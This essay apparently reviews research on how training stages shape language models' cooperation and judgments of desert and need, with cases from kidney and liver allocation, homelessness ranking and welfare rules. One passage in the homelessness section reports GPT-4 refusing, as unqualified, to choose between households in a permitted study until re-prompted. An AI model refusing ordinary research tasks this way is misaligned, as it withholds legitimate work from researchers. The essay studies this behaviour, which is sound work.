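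The correlation also doesn't measure how much weight a model gives to another player's conduct. Suppose people accept 80 percent of offers from partners who have treated them fairly and 20 percent of offers from partners who haven't. A model that predicts 80 and 20 percent gets the same correlation as one that predicts 52 and 48 percent, though the second barely responds to the partner's conduct. A base model can therefore have the higher correlation and still give reciprocity less weight than people do.

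*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a score that does penalize the second model. The score depends on the probability a model gave to each person's exact response. The data cover 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, and base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the effect for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

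Binz and colleagues found a decline in every type of experiment, with the largest in language and reasoning tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding that aligned models predict one-shot games and lotteries better. The results may differ because the studies use different scores, only one of which penalizes overconfidence. However, Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence alone did not explain their result.

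Later training can make models more like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on human responses from psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training, Centaur predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model did. Fine-tuning on people's choices about who should get a kidney made models choose the lighter drinker about as often as people did, but fine-tuning on judgments of fair division mostly failed.

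### Which stage of training changes cooperation

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant mixes the effects of at least two kinds of training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated them by testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. For each of seven model lineages, it tested the base model, the version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a version that had then received preference training or another form of training with rewards.

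Copies of each checkpoint played 200 rounds of several games with one another. They could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. The researchers also varied the payoffs, for example by lowering what each player got back from a contribution to a public good.

| | Base model | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes to the public good, highest return | 60% | 43% | 42% |
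| Contributes to the public good, lowest return | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| Pays to help others, highest benefit | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Change in cooperation with a longer visible history | −1 point | −8 points | −11 points |

The first three rows show play with 40 visible rounds, and the last averages six games. Later training made models less cooperative in these games and more sensitive to how much they gave up by cooperating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training makes models kind in all circumstances. Most of the change also came before preference training. Learning from example answers added about 7 points to the drop in cooperation with a longer history, while the last stage added about 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

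However, three of the seven base models contributed to the public good at least 98 percent of the time regardless of the return. They may have been picking the same option every time, in which case part of the apparent loss of cooperation came from models starting to respond to the game.

In single decisions with no history, the last stage of training made models contribute to the public good about 9 percentage points more often than they did after training on examples. The difference vanished in repeated play. This is roughly what one would expect if raters reward answers that look cooperative on their own and never see how the model behaves over 200 rounds, but the effect varied considerably between lineages.

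Liu and colleagues also followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven checkpoints. The table gives averages across five games, and the last column shows how many points cooperation fell in repeated play as it became less rewarding.

| Latest training | Cooperates in a single decision | Cooperates in repeated play | Fall as payoffs worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 46% | 5.3 |
| Example answers | 40% | 45% | 12.1 |
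| Human preferences | 56% | 39% | 12.6 |
| Following explicit instructions | 67% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 66% | 54% | 6.8 |
| Programming | 61% | 53% | 12.6 |
| Repairing software | 62% | 52% | 12.8 |

Preference training raised cooperation in single decisions by 16 points and lowered it in repeated play by 7. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit instructions, raised cooperation in both. It also almost eliminated the model's response to payoffs and reduced the effect of a longer history from 20 points to 11.

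The model became more cooperative and less sensitive to circumstances, which fits the causal claim, but this change followed training on instructions, which had nothing to do with whether an answer sounded fair. The model's sensitivity to payoffs then returned during training on mathematics and programming. The estimates vary considerably between runs, and payoffs are not the same as desert or reciprocity. Still, anyone who compared only the base and final models could easily have credited preference training with changes that came from other stages.

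Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a similar pattern for opinions on contested topics such as immigration. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

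Preference training usually changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset often express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. They call the changes minimal, which seems to understate them, because one training method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built a dataset whose paired answers did differ in values, preference training could reshape the model's opinions, and the results depended on the method.

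The two kinds of training are also hard to separate, because a model can pick up the effects of preference training by imitating another model's answers. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which had already been through preference training, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained on them became so neutral.

### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether chatbot training changes moral choices. In their first study, models from 2024 and 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. Nine pitted self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and models gave more altruistic answers than people did. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, models showed a stronger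 preference for inaction (omission bias) than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

Researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The chatbot version strongly favored inaction and answering "no", while the base model and Centaur did not (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between developers, because the versions share the same origins. It is also evidence against the idea that these biases come straight from the training text.

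Omission bias could help explain why models in the later kidney study often declined to choose when allowed to, although declining helped neither patient. A model that avoids acting would do this even if it had no view about desert. Choosing a lottery is less clearly inaction, but it spares the model from passing over a particular patient.

The comparison covers only one model family and doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of training on example answers. It traced the source of the models' biases toward inaction and toward answering "no", so it is weaker evidence about where their altruism came from. None of the versions had to divide a scarce good between claimants who had behaved differently.

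### Why a simple account fails

In the public-goods game run by Liu and colleagues, training moved model families in different directions, which suggests that preference training doesn't push every model toward the same idea of fairness. With the highest return and 40 visible rounds, Zephyr's contributions rose from 48 percent in the base model to 57 percent after training on example answers and 91 percent after preference training. DeepSeekMath's fell from 99 to 36 and then 4 percent, but it is a mathematics model whose last stage used a different kind of reward training, so the two weren't taught the same thing. Tülu 3 did receive preference training, and its contributions also fell at both steps, from 99 to 51 and then 45 percent.

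In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that instruction tuning did not shift models in a common direction outside economic games either. The models had to choose between a local custom and a personal preference, such as waiting for the host before eating or starting while the food is hot. After tuning, Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen became more likely to favor the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to favor the custom. Borah and colleagues suggest that training can emphasize respect for norms in one model and the user's freedom in another.

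An early study also found effects that a simple aversion to blame can't explain. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), larger instruction-tuned GPT models recommended more equal splits than smaller ones and were more likely to recommend proportionate punishments and rejecting stingy offers. GPT models without instruction tuning didn't show these trends, so the researchers suggested that the tuning played a crucial role. If so, it encouraged both equal sharing and negative reciprocity.

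Finished models often judge harshly too. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 kinds of bad behavior that a sample of Americans had already rated. The models rated unfair conduct, such as copying a classmate's exam answers, as worse than people did on average. In the kidney study, models also held patient B responsible for the harmful habit. Models readily assign blame, so if training discourages anything here, it is probably assigning blame when the blamed person would suffer badly.

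In Kirgis's study, models from the same developer gave similar ratings, and more capable models' ratings were further from the human average. These results would be consistent with developers' training practices shaping the models' values. But models from one developer also tend to share training text, and Kirgis says the study's design makes it impossible to determine which stage of training the differences come from.

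Some reasoning models contributed far less to a public good than similar models that don't reason, while others contributed almost as much. Both kinds of model had been through preference training, so preference training alone can't explain such different results.

### Turning generosity up and down inside a model

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognizable meaning.

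The model played a dictator game under two prompts that differed in a single word, describing it as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave away 49 percent of the money under the generous prompt and 22 percent under the selfish one. With neither description it gave 46 percent, close to the generous result. Zhang and colleagues identified 2,048 features whose activity consistently differed between the two prompts.

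They then kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. The model gave 10.3 points less when they replaced 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks. Replacing a similar number of features linked to quicker judgments lowered giving by only 1 point, and replacing randomly chosen features had even less effect. This shows that the first group of features helps cause the giving.

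The researchers also combined the differences into a steering vector **f**, a direction that they could add to the model's internal state **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α**f**

A positive α pushes the model toward its generous state and a negative α toward its selfish one. The same vector also worked in games that weren't used to build it. As an investor in the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4 percent of its money. It sent 43.2 percent with α at 1 and 2.8 percent with α at −1. Steering barely changed its answers to three numerical puzzles, so it didn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

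The "altruism" vector may control something closer to a norm of equal division than to altruism. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the model's offers, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A purely altruistic responder would accept very little and let the proposer keep the rest.

These results don't show where the features came from, because a feature can control giving regardless of which stage of training created it. Zhang and colleagues studied only the finished chat model, but the same method could be applied to the base version of Llama 3.1. If the vector also changed giving there, the base model would already have learned the relevant features from text. If those features were also less active in the base model under a neutral prompt, later training would have made existing features more active.

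That comparison still couldn't separate the effect of preference training from the effect of training on example answers. Testing them separately is possible with Tülu 3, because its developers built it on the Llama 3.1 base model and released versions from before and after preference training.

No one has used steering to study desert either. Zhang and colleagues varied how generous the model was, but not what the recipient had done. A simple extension would be to have the recipient earn the money in only some cases, and check whether a more generous model still distinguishes between recipients who earned it and those who didn't.

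### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have run vignettes about desert and need on every training checkpoint of one model while also varying the reward data. The models and methods needed for such a study already exist. OLMo 3, one of the lineages in *COOPSHIFT*, has public checkpoints from each main training stage, and Bhatia and colleagues have shown how to vary the values in preference data.

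The kidney vignette would give both patients equal prospects and vary whether patient B knew about the risk or had no way to find out. A money vignette could use Ana and Ben, and vary the number of boxes and Ben's poverty separately. People would answer the same questions.

For each checkpoint s, the response to desert in the kidney case is

Rₛ = Pₛ(A gets the kidney when B knew) − Pₛ(A gets the kidney when B could not have known)

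A checkpoint underweights desert if its Rₛ is smaller than the same difference measured in people. The effect of preference training is the change in Rₛ from the checkpoint just before that training to the one just after. The researchers could calculate a response to need in the same way, by changing how poor Ben is while keeping the number of boxes fixed.

They would then repeat the preference training with two sets of reward data. Raters would prefer answers that let past conduct affect what someone receives in one set, and answers that set conduct aside in the other. The questions, length and tone should be the same in both, and neither should include cases about kidneys or packing boxes. Otherwise the model could repeat what it learned about those cases, and the experiment wouldn't show whether a general habit carries over to them.

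| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Preference training | The response to desert changes at the preference stage and depends on the reward data |
| Example answers | It changes before the preference stage and depends on the examples |
| Training text | It is already weaker than people's in the base model |
| Medical ethics | It is weak for kidneys but not for money |
| Reasoning | It weakens after training to reason, or when the model writes out its reasoning |

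Base models are difficult to test because they often continue a question instead of answering it. Shapira and colleagues found that the probability base models gave to the possible decisions fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent when the prompt didn't end in a structured line for the answer. The experiment would need such a line at every checkpoint, as well as several wordings of each vignette.

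The experiment would need to cover more than one model lineage, because Zephyr and Tülu 3 responded so differently to similar training. Results from small open models may not hold for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, two of the models in the kidney study. Only the developers of those two models could run the experiment on them, because the earlier checkpoints haven't been released.

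## Whether the difference matters for triage and welfare

Even if an experiment proved that preference training makes models underweight desert, developers would still have to decide whether to correct it. Most people in the kidney survey passed over the patient with the harmful habit, while most models left the choice to chance. This difference is a fault only if the models should have chosen as people did.

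Some writers hold that public decisions should follow public judgment, so a model that ignores desert would be defective. Others think that medicine is right to set blame aside, so a model that copied public judgment would be worse. Still others think that the hospital or agency's own lawful rule should decide, and that any weighting a model adds, in either direction, is a risk.

### Letting the public decide

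Some researchers who build allocation software from people's moral judgments support the first view. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers show people many pairs of patients, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a formula to the answers. The formula often gives each attribute a fixed weight and adds up a score for each patient.

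The main argument for this approach is that the people a decision affects should have a say in it. On this view, a hospital that let a model allocate the kidney by coin flip would be overriding the people it serves. The public also provides the donated organs and tax money, and may be less willing to contribute if it finds the results unfair.

But people's judgments can shift even within an hour. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans in 2024, asking which attributes should matter and then presenting three pairs of patients. Four changed their minds during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should count. Another had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information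 might change their minds.

Participants disagreed about whether smoking and drinking should count, and those who counted them had different reasons. Some wanted to know whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others were judging the patient's past behavior, which one said should "absolutely matter" if the patient had known the risk. Only the second reason is about desert. A formula fitted to people's choices can't separate the two reasons, so it might keep penalizing a former drinker whose doctor expects no relapse, even if most of the public had only been worried about relapse.

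The study doesn't show how often people change their minds in general. It was small, and the researchers took two of the three pairs from earlier work in which many people had given different answers at different times. Changing one's mind after thinking about the reasons may be an improvement. The interviews are therefore a better argument against treating quick survey answers as the public's considered view than against consulting the public.

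A harder problem is that human allocations reflect preferences few people would defend. In the surveys of pay and unemployment benefits, respondents gave less to women and to most immigrants. Anyone who wants models to follow the public has to filter out these preferences using some standard other than public judgment.

Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 recommended caution and significant human oversight.

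### Setting blame aside

The second view draws on a long debate in medical ethics. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight principles and argue that no single one is enough.

| Aim | Principle | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Include |
| | First come, first served | Exclude |
| Favor the worst-off | Sickest first | Exclude |
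| | Youngest first | Include |
| Maximize total benefit | Save the most lives | Include |
| | Save the most years of life | Include |
| Promote and reward usefulness | Priority for people whose work others need | Include in some emergencies |
| | Reciprocity | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses |

Persad and colleagues note that many people call reciprocity desert. It could give priority to past organ donors, volunteers in vaccine research, or people whose healthy habits reduced their need for care. They support priority for organ donors, who made a serious sacrifice, but warn that checking whether someone lived healthily could require "time-consuming, intrusive, and demeaning inquiries".

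In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by judging patients' social worth, and they favored parents and churchgoers. One critic objected that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly there if his kidneys had failed.

*Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) applies similar values to a pandemic. It recommends that doctors first try to save the most lives, then consider how long patients are likely to live, and use a lottery to choose between patients with similar prospects. It does not penalize patients for causing their own illness.

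The pandemic framework would recommend a lottery for the two patients in the choice vignette, because they had the same prospects. This is the best argument that the models in the later kidney study were right. The match isn't perfect, because Emanuel and colleagues propose lotteries for urgent treatments such as ventilators. They note that kidneys usually go to whoever has waited longest, since patients can survive for a time without a transplant.

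Both frameworks give past conduct some weight, though. Emanuel and colleagues would give some priority to participants in vaccine and treatment research, as a reward for the risk they took, but only as a tiebreaker between patients with similar prospects. If patient A had volunteered for a vaccine trial, a model that still allocated a ventilator at random would underweight reciprocity by the standards of medical ethics. The kidney studies didn't include such a case.

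Medical ethicists also disagree about need. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first when there is a lasting shortage, because it ignores how much each patient would benefit and who will become sick later. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), they respond to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who support treating the sickest first. A developer who wanted a model to follow medical ethics would still have to choose between competing accounts of need.

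### The case for counting responsibility

Some philosophers think medicine is wrong to set responsibility aside. *Drinking in the last chance saloon* (Albertsen, 2016) defends the luck egalitarian view that a distribution is just only if people's relative positions reflect choices they are responsible for. Albertsen imagines two men, Jack and James, with similar incomes, education, family histories and knowledge of the risks of alcohol. Only Jack drinks heavily. Twenty years later both need a new liver, James for reasons unrelated to alcohol. Albertsen argues that Jack still has a claim to help, but that his choices have weakened it, so James should go first.

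Albertsen's argument is entirely about desert, so it directly challenges a model that leaves cases like Jack's to chance. It doesn't rely on Jack benefiting less from a transplant, and Albertsen cites evidence that patients with alcohol-related liver disease now survive about as long after one as other patients do.

*Justice and liability in organ allocation* reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with the ethics of self-defense. It argues that alcoholics are in general morally liable to lower priority for livers, but accepts that the policy faces practical obstacles and that singling them out may seem unfair. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation* (2024) is more cautious and would let the theory guide policy only in clearly defined circumstances.

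One common objection is inconsistency. Albertsen quotes the bioethicist Caplan, who argued that equity would also require penalizing people whose injuries came from horseback riding, speeding, or owning a large dog or a swimming pool. Albertsen accepts that luck egalitarians must in principle give lower priority to anyone responsible for their own poor health. Many people who would pass over a heavy drinker would probably not apply that rule to everyone.

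Another objection is that responsibility is hard to establish. A drinker may have grown up with alcoholic parents, have a genetic tendency toward addiction, or not have understood the risk. Albertsen therefore prefers individual assessments to a penalty for everyone with the disease. Individual assessments make the policy fairer but bring back the intrusive questions that worry Persad and colleagues.

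Patients who know that an honest answer about their drinking could keep them from getting a liver have a reason to lie to their doctors, which could make their treatment worse. So intrusion may still be a worry when a model advises, even though the patient's drinking is often already in the medical record.

### Following the institution's rule

Emanuel and colleagues want a higher authority to write allocation guidelines, so that individual doctors don't have to improvise and patients in the same position receive the same treatment. They also want clinicians, patients and public officials to take part in a transparent process for setting priorities.

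The argument is arguably stronger for a model. An unusually harsh doctor affects only their own patients, while one model might advise hundreds of hospitals. A model's users also can't vote to change its weights, and may not know what they are. On this view, Llama-4-Scout, which almost always passed over the patient with the habit, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never did, would be equally unsuitable as sources of policy.

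Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, make a similar point about welfare. They acknowledge that the scoring systems used to prioritize homeless people have biases and inconsistencies, but note that the decision to use them at least came from a social and political process.

One objection is that a lawful rule can be bad. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, describe a survey that Los Angeles used to rank people for housing. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the survey did not measure vulnerability accurately. The housing authority later revised the survey and stopped using the score to set priority. A model that faithfully applied the old rule would have reproduced its bias.

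Rules also leave gaps. Pokharel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it. Some discretion may therefore be useful, and a model that fills such gaps has to weigh the claims somehow. Supporters of the third view can accept this if the institution decides where discretion begins and checks how the model uses it.

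### The same conduct under different rules

Current rules give conduct very different weights, depending on the good and the purpose of the program.

| Setting | Main basis for a claim | Role of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Urgency | None |
| Liver transplants, US | Urgency, once a center has listed the patient | Drinking can affect whether a center lists the patient |
| Unemployment insurance, Germany | Past contributions and pay | Quitting a job usually delays payment |
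| Food assistance, US | Low income | Many adults must work or train to keep it |
| Housing for homeless people, US | Vulnerability | Drug use or time in jail can raise priority |

Emergency departments normally treat the sickest patients first. American law requires nearly all emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and to stabilize any emergency, regardless of the patient's ability to pay. If a drunk driver and the pedestrian he hit arrive together, the staff decide whom to treat first by the severity of their injuries. A model that gave desert any weight in triage would break the rule of treating the sickest first.

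The United States ranks liver transplant candidates mainly by a score called MELD, which runs from 6 to 40 and estimates how urgently each one needs a transplant. A patient's drinking doesn't lower the score. According to UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, transplant programs can ask a national board for a different score if they think the calculated one misrepresents a patient's urgency.

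The difference can matter earlier, when a transplant center decides whether to put a patient on the list. Many centers used to require six months without alcohol. According to AASLD, the American association of liver specialists, a 1997 report endorsed the requirement because it gave the liver time to recover and helped predict whether the patient would stay sober. Both reasons concern benefit rather than blame, but AASLD says the rule came to work as a punishment for many patients.

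New guidance from AASLD and the American Society of Transplantation (AST) moves away from this. HCPLive (2025) reports that the length of abstinence alone should not determine eligibility, and that centers should consider whether patients can follow their treatment and have social support and access to addiction care. AASLD's *Mandates and best practices for liver transplant in alcohol-associated liver disease* says that American centers still have no standard policy, although alcohol-associated disease is now the most common reason for a liver transplant there. In AST's *Additional Questions PSECOP Ethics Webinar 1.15.26* (2026), a doctor from Toronto describes a program that assesses all patients with alcohol-related disease the same way and offers them addiction care after the transplant. A model would therefore need to know which center's policy to apply.

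In contributory insurance, a claim depends partly on past conduct. German workers generally qualify for unemployment insurance after 12 months of insured work in the last 30 months. One year of contributions entitles them to six months of benefits, and two years to a full year. Someone who quits without good reason usually gets nothing for the first 12 weeks. The law thus gives weight to both reciprocity and desert, much as the public did in the survey of unemployed claimants. A model that recommended the same payment for everyone out of work would deny people benefits they had paid for.

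Some benefits depend on current effort instead. In the American food assistance program, adults up to age 64 who can work and have no child under 14 can generally receive help for only three months in three years, unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Some supporters of this rule see it as a matter of desert, while others see it as an incentive to find work. A caseworker has to apply the rule and its exemptions in either case.

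In housing for homeless people, conduct that usually counts against someone can count in their favor. Johnston and colleagues say that federal rules require Los Angeles to prioritize people by vulnerability. People answer a survey about whether drinking or drug use has ever led to an eviction and whether they have recently spent time in jail. A yes can count as a sign of vulnerability and move them up the list. In Lukk's experiment, models gave less money to people whose drinking had caused their hardship. If models did the same when prioritizing people for housing, they would work against the federal rules.

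### How two points can reorder a waiting list

A small weight on desert can change who gets a liver. Albertsen discusses a proposal by two other philosophers, Veatch and Glannon, to deduct one or two points from the MELD scores of patients with alcohol-related disease. If w is the number of points deducted, and a is 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else, then

adjusted score = MELD − w × a

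Suppose five patients could all use the same donated liver, and w is 2.

| Patient | MELD | Alcohol-related | Adjusted score | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 32 | Yes | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Petra | 31 | No | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Quinn | 30 | Yes | 28 | 3 | 4 |
| Rosa | 29 | No | 29 | 4 | 3 |
| Sam | 27 | No | 27 | 5 | 5 |

Two points is about 6 percent of the scale, but four of the five patients change places. If only one liver arrives in time, Petra gets it instead of Omar. If three arrive, Rosa gets one instead of Quinn. With two or four livers, the same patients get them under both rankings.

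Deducting two points has the same effect as recording the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, as 19 percent lower than it really is. In the formula that Albertsen gives, which the United States has since revised, the score includes 9.57 times the natural logarithm of creatinine. Solving 9.57 × ln(r) = −2, where r is the ratio of recorded to actual creatinine, gives r = 0.81.

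Veatch and Glannon proposed an open deduction that patients and doctors could challenge. A model that ranks the five patients from their medical files might apply a similar penalty without anyone noticing, because the order Petra, Omar, Rosa, Quinn, Sam is plausible. To find the penalty, the hospital would have to resubmit the files with only the cause of the disease changed.

A model could just as easily make the opposite error. If a country had adopted the deduction and the model did not apply it, Omar would receive the liver that the law assigned to Petra.

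In this example, any deduction between one and three points produces the new order, and any deduction below one point keeps the old one. If a model's implicit weight varied around one point from run to run, the recipient would depend on which run the hospital used.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues tested for this kind of instability using records of people who had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. The records contained answers to the VI-SPDAT, the vulnerability questionnaire also used in Los Angeles, from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people assessed between 2021 and 2024. To keep the data private, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers.

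The researchers showed each model two households at a time and had it choose which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term program with case management, and which should get emergency shelter. They presented about 40 percent of all possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults, and combined the results into a ranking. They did this twice with each model.

The table shows how closely the rankings correlated. A negative figure means that one ranking tends to reverse the other.

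| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT score, each run | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT score, each run | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Neither model came close to reproducing its own ranking. DeepSeek's two rankings of young people were almost unrelated, so a young person near the top in one run could easily have been near the bottom in the other. Llama's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT scores. Correlations with a second score used in St. Louis to measure medical frailty were also close to zero.

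The answers that most influenced the rankings changed between runs too. Having been in jail more than ten times was among the five strongest influences on one of Llama's rankings of single adults and one of DeepSeek's, but it moved people up one ranking and down the other. Missing answers also affected several rankings, although a blank is weak evidence about how vulnerable someone is.

Pokharel and colleagues then checked which rankings best predicted who had received intensive housing help. Each ranking's score is the chance that it places a randomly chosen recipient above a randomly chosen non-recipient, so guessing scores 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking, including those based on the official scores, fell between 0.51 and 0.57.

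These figures are weak evidence that models are worse than the official scores at matching caseworkers. Only 68 single adults received intensive help, and the margins of error for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap. Caseworkers were also supposed to consult the official scores, which gives those scores an advantage in this comparison. And help often depended on whether a suitable home was free that day, which no ranking could predict.

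The low correlations with the VI-SPDAT also need careful interpretation. The prompt mentioned that providers consider need and available resources, but it left out the local rule that the most vulnerable household should come first. The experiment therefore measured the models' default priorities rather than their ability to follow a rule. Pokharel and colleagues wanted to measure these defaults because they expect busy staff to use models without much preparation, which they call "vibe prioritization".

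The instability between runs is harder to excuse, because even a model with the wrong priorities should apply them consistently. The results may have varied because the models often picked a household by its position in the prompt, as two larger models did in the first kidney study. Both models in the ranking test are small and now old, so current models may well be more stable. The test would be easy to repeat with a current open-weight model under the same privacy rules.

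### When models resemble lay people

A second part of *Street-Level AI* used eight larger models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to repeat an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants had chosen between households in ten pairs. The data came from public tables, so the researchers could send it to commercial models. They asked each model about every pair ten times under each of four conditions.

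Some prompts included a prediction of whether each household would become homeless again within two years. A model could prioritize vulnerability by choosing the household at higher risk, or good outcomes by choosing the one at lower risk.

Without the predictions, most models gave the same answer to a given pair each time but followed no clear principle across pairs, much as people had. When the models saw only the predictions, each became highly consistent. Seven of the eight favored the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 put vulnerability first. When the models saw both the household data and the predictions, most moved toward the priority they had shown with the predictions alone. People had also become more consistent when they could see the risk.

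Making a prediction before choosing led about a third of people to switch from prioritizing vulnerability to prioritizing outcomes, but had no clear effect on the models. GPT-4 at first refused to choose on the grounds that it was unqualified, so the researchers repeated the prompt until it answered.

The models' similarity to lay people would count in their favor on the first view but is irrelevant on the third, because the public does not allocate housing in St. Louis. A model can therefore resemble the public and still be wrong for the institution that uses it. Seven of the eight models leaned toward outcomes when they were given only the risk predictions, although the local policy puts vulnerability first.

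### Experts who disagree with each other

Models could instead follow experts, if the experts agreed. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 170 scenarios about homelessness policy. Forty were set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend and Macau, and ten had no particular location. Each listed four policies, such as different ways to spend an emergency housing fund. Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten scenarios set in their city and the ten general ones.

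| City | GPT-4.1 and the experts chose the same policy | The two experts chose the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. With four options, chance would produce 25 percent agreement, and each figure for the two experts comes from only ten scenarios, so the differences between cities may mean little. On the general scenarios, experts from different cities agreed only a third of the time.

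When they disagreed, experts more often chose policies that built skills or a sense of belonging, while GPT-4.1 favored protection from immediate physical harm. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their cars, the expert preferred grants to turn properties into stable housing, and GPT-4.1 preferred a supervised parking lot. A model that prioritizes urgent need may neglect the help that would let people leave homelessness.

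Le Coz and colleagues also simulated three of the Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. GPT-4.1's policies met simulated people's needs slightly better. This is weak evidence that the model was right, because another language model, DeepSeek-R1, decided how each policy would change the simulated people's behavior. GPT-4.1 had also written nearly all of the scenarios and policies.

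The benchmark shows that "do what an expert would do" is often too vague an instruction. Because it covers programs rather than individual claimants, it can't show how much weight experts give to desert.

### What the law requires, and who is using models

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care, or when it is used to triage emergency patients. The duties for such systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

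The classification depends largely on what a system is for. An organization that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool can take on the duties of a developer. It is harder to regulate a caseworker who privately pastes a file into a chatbot and asks who should go first.

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that serve as a main basis for decisions about access to government services. The memorandum doesn't bind the states and cities that run much of the country's welfare system.

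People already use language models in this work, mostly in supporting roles. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that reads transcripts of unemployment benefit appeals and drafts a decision for a human official to review. The appeals can depend on whether someone quit for good reason or lost the job through misconduct, so how the model treats desert could affect the draft. Pokharel and colleagues also mention a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who used ChatGPT in a court case, and the authorities then ordered a ban.

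Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who help to shape housing priorities in Los Angeles. In general, they welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool if it was carefully designed and worked alongside human decision-makers. The tool they discussed, which is not a language model, uses past records to estimate which kind of help would let each person leave homelessness. It then assigns people to queues within limits that the authority sets, such as equal rates of housing across racial groups.
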